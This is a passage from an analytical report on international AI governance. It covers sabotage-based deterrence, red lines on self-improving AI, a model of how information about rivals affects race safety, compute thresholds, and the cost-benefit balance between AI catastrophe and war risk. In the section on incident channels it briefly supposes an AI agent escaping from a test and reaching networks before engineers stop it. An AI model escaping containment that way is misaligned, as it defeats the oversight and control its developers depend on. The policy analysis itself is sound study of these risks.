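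Deterrence also requires each side to know what would provoke an attack. The main red line in the proposal is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human help. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, so an outsider might struggle to tell when people had stopped contributing. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis calls the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. He also thinks recursion could take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it takes months or years.

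They add that a red line can work without being precise. American generals have suggested they would answer a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is imperfect because recursion would happen inside a data centre, where it would be harder to notice than a blackout.

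Even a clear threat of sabotage might not deter a country from racing. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, that a country loses about as much by stopping its programme as by having it sabotaged. Suppose a government values success at 100 and must spend 10 on the attempt. If sabotage does no harm beyond stopping the programme, the attempt is worthwhile unless sabotage is more than 90% likely to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even if it failed to deter, because the racing country would have to spend money on protection and might choose less risky methods.

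The final condition is that the victim's retaliation stays limited. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which considers a similar system, cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. These cases are weak evidence about the United States and China, because Germany was already at war with the Allies, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

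Protecting data centres might make an attack less tempting, but it would also undermine MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining open to sabotage. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists three ways to avert a preventive strike: make it unlikely to succeed, threaten to punish it, or reward restraint, for example by sharing technology. Hardening or hiding data centres would do the first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

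Mueller also points out that a victim may not know who carried out a covert attack. Hendrycks and Khoja do not think this matters for deterrence, since sabotage stops a project whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. But it matters for retaliation, because a government whose training run failed from a software fault might blame a rival and hit back. Sabotage therefore seems more useful as a last resort to back up an agreement with inspections than as a replacement for one.

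### When knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer

Inspections and incident reports tell each side how advanced the other is, which can make a race safer or more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, show this with a model of two states that compete to build a dangerous military technology. It makes these assumptions:

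- Each state starts with a fixed research capability, drawn at random from the same range.
- Each state chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and every unit of safety lowers its performance in the race by one unit.
- The winner uses the technology, and its safety level is the chance that this goes well. Otherwise a disaster harms both states equally.
- A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if its rival wins safely. The number η measures enmity, or how much the state minds losing.

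A state's chance of winning is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead))

where the lead is its performance minus its rival's, and m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 1, luck matters most, and a lead of 0.1 gives only about a 52% chance of winning. If m is 20, the same lead gives about 88%. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety buys a much better chance of victory.

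When each state knows its own and its rival's capability, the danger depends on the gap between the two. In an extremely decisive race, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1, which is perfect safety. With η = 0.9, a leader that is 0.45 ahead chooses a safety level of 50%, and one that is 0.09 ahead chooses 10%. A leader that is at least 0.9 ahead can be perfectly safe and still win. When the gap is smaller, the laggard keeps cutting safety to overtake until winning dangerously is no better than letting the leader win, so the leader has to cut safety too to stay in front.

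When each state knows only its own capability, weaker states take more risks because they fear they are behind, while stronger ones can be more careful. In a very decisive race, a reckless state then wins only if both states are weak. If the states know each other's capabilities, the danger arises instead when they are close together. Two states drawn at random are close together more often than they are both weak, provided the range of capabilities is wide enough. So if the race is very decisive and the states are hostile, sharing information makes a disaster more likely.

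In less decisive races, sharing information makes a disaster less likely. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and even close rivals gain little by cutting safety. In a simulation with η = 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, openness was safer when m, the decisiveness of the race, was below about 6, and secrecy was safer above that. At m = 6, a capability lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning. In the model, a disaster is never more likely when states do not know even their own capabilities than when each knows only its own.

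Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these results with history. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, so the United States built quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Openness might have slowed that race. But the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States sped up. These cases fit the model but are not strong tests of it. For instance, Khrushchev was bluffing about his missiles, and the model does not include bluffing.

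For the question of war, the main limitation is that the disaster in the model is an accident. The model is therefore about q, the chance of an AI catastrophe without a war, and gives neither state the option of attacking the other. Adding Katzke and Futerman's argument about preventive attack suggests that the same information can move the two risks in opposite directions:

| What both sides learn | Effect on accidents (q) | Effect on preventive attack (p) |
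|---|---|---|
| They are close together | Higher in a decisive race, because both cut safety | Lower, because each still hopes to win |
| They are far apart | Lower, because they compete less | Higher, because the laggard may see force as its only chance |

### What incident channels and monitors should report

These results support telling a rival about accidents without revealing how capable a system is. If an AI agent escapes from a test, the government could report which networks the agent reached and how engineers stopped it, but leave out how well it performed. Governments could share more about capabilities while the path to superintelligence is still uncertain. If success seemed close and the winner's advantage decisive, the same information could lead both sides to cut back on safety.

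Monitors could likewise report only whether a country had kept to a limit. If two rivals bound by a limit learned that the race between them was close, they could not respond by rushing ahead without breaking the agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues did not include agreements in their model, and they note that information may play a different role when states can make agreements.

Daley adds that both sides will want a system of warnings only if neither expects a small lead to last. A side that expects a permanent advantage has little reason to warn its rival of a breakthrough. An incident channel may therefore work well for ordinary accidents but fail just before one side gains a decisive lead, when the other would most want a warning.

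### A fixed threshold permits more each year

Compute thresholds give monitors something definite to check, but better algorithms weaken them. At the rate quoted earlier, the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a fixed limit of 10²⁴ operations would permit a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start. To keep the limit equally strict, members would have to cut it to a third of its previous level every year. The last column of this table gives the time that 16 H100 chips at full speed, the largest group MIRI's draft would allow outside monitored facilities, would need to reach each limit:

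| Years after signing | Equally strict limit, in operations | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

By the fifth year, inspectors would have to find secret training runs that use few chips and last only a few days. A lower limit would also cover more projects that are harmless.

A more precise definition of dangerous AI might not help. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warned that the more exactly a red line specifies something measurable, such as a benchmark score, the less closely it matches the risk it should capture. One former researcher at a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This is a reasonable defence of compute thresholds, since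 two rivals may agree on a count of operations when they cannot agree on what is dangerous.

But an outdated threshold could cause a war even if nobody cheated. One country might build a dangerous model without exceeding the limit, and its rival would then have to accept the danger or attack a country that had complied. Regular revisions would make this less likely, although the country with better algorithms would have a reason to delay them.

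### A deal between two leaders and everyone else

The United States and China could reach a deal more easily than 190 countries could, but their deal might give them lasting power over the rest. If both stopped training and made everyone else stop, they would keep the best models and most of the advanced chips. They could also use the rules to keep out competitors.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Mueller, propose an "AI cartel" in which leading states and companies would enforce standards, such as watermarks or special hardware, that make military AI recognisable. Companies would join to get better prices from governments and to avoid losing access to valuable markets. The standards could make verification much easier, and the cartel would not need to limit how capable AI becomes. But its members would write the rules, and a new company or a poorer country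 might be unable to afford the required hardware.

Excluded countries could also cause conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A real halt should ease such a country's fears, because the leaders would stop too. An agreement that let the two leaders continue together under a safety exemption could worsen those fears, since every other country would face both leaders at once.

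The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that many countries will accept a lower status in return for something useful. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the treaty offers its members peaceful nuclear technology, and that Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but chose not to run the risks of a race. Wasil and colleagues suggest access to safe models as a similar inducement for AI. Countries might be less willing to accept that offer, because a country can have nuclear power without a bomb, but some of AI's civilian benefits may require the systems that the agreement forbids.

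### How much extra risk of war a limit is worth

Suppose an AI catastrophe would do $200 trillion of damage and a major war would do $20 trillion. A limit on frontier training that halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe, from 0.1% to 0.05%, would reduce expected losses by $100 billion a year. If the limit also raised the yearly chance of war from 1% to 1.5%, it would add $100 billion a year in expected losses and cancel the gain.

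The result depends heavily on the value of X:

| Damage from an AI catastrophe (X) | Yearly saving from halving q | Yearly chance of war (p) that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| $20 trillion | $10 billion | 1.05% |
| $200 trillion | $100 billion | 1.5% |
| $2,000 trillion | $1 trillion | 6% |

Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe would be about as bad as a major war should reject the limit if it raises the risk of war even slightly. But a person who counts the loss of all future generations might choose the bottom row, or a much larger figure, and accept a considerable risk of war to prevent extinction.

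But anyone who counts future generations in X should count them in the damage from war too. If one major war in a hundred also led to a loss of $2,000 trillion, the average damage from a war would rise from $20 trillion to about $40 trillion. The limit would then be worthwhile only if p were below 3.5%, instead of 6%.

The table leaves out the cost of the limit. The $500 billion a year in lost benefits assumed earlier for a halt would cancel half the saving in the bottom row and far exceed the savings in the other two. The estimate of q matters just as much. If q started at 0.01%, halving it would save only $10 billion a year, even with X at $200 trillion.

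If a trusted halt lowered both q and the risk of war, these disagreements would matter less, because the halt would serve both aims. The remaining question would be whether its benefits outweighed its drawbacks.
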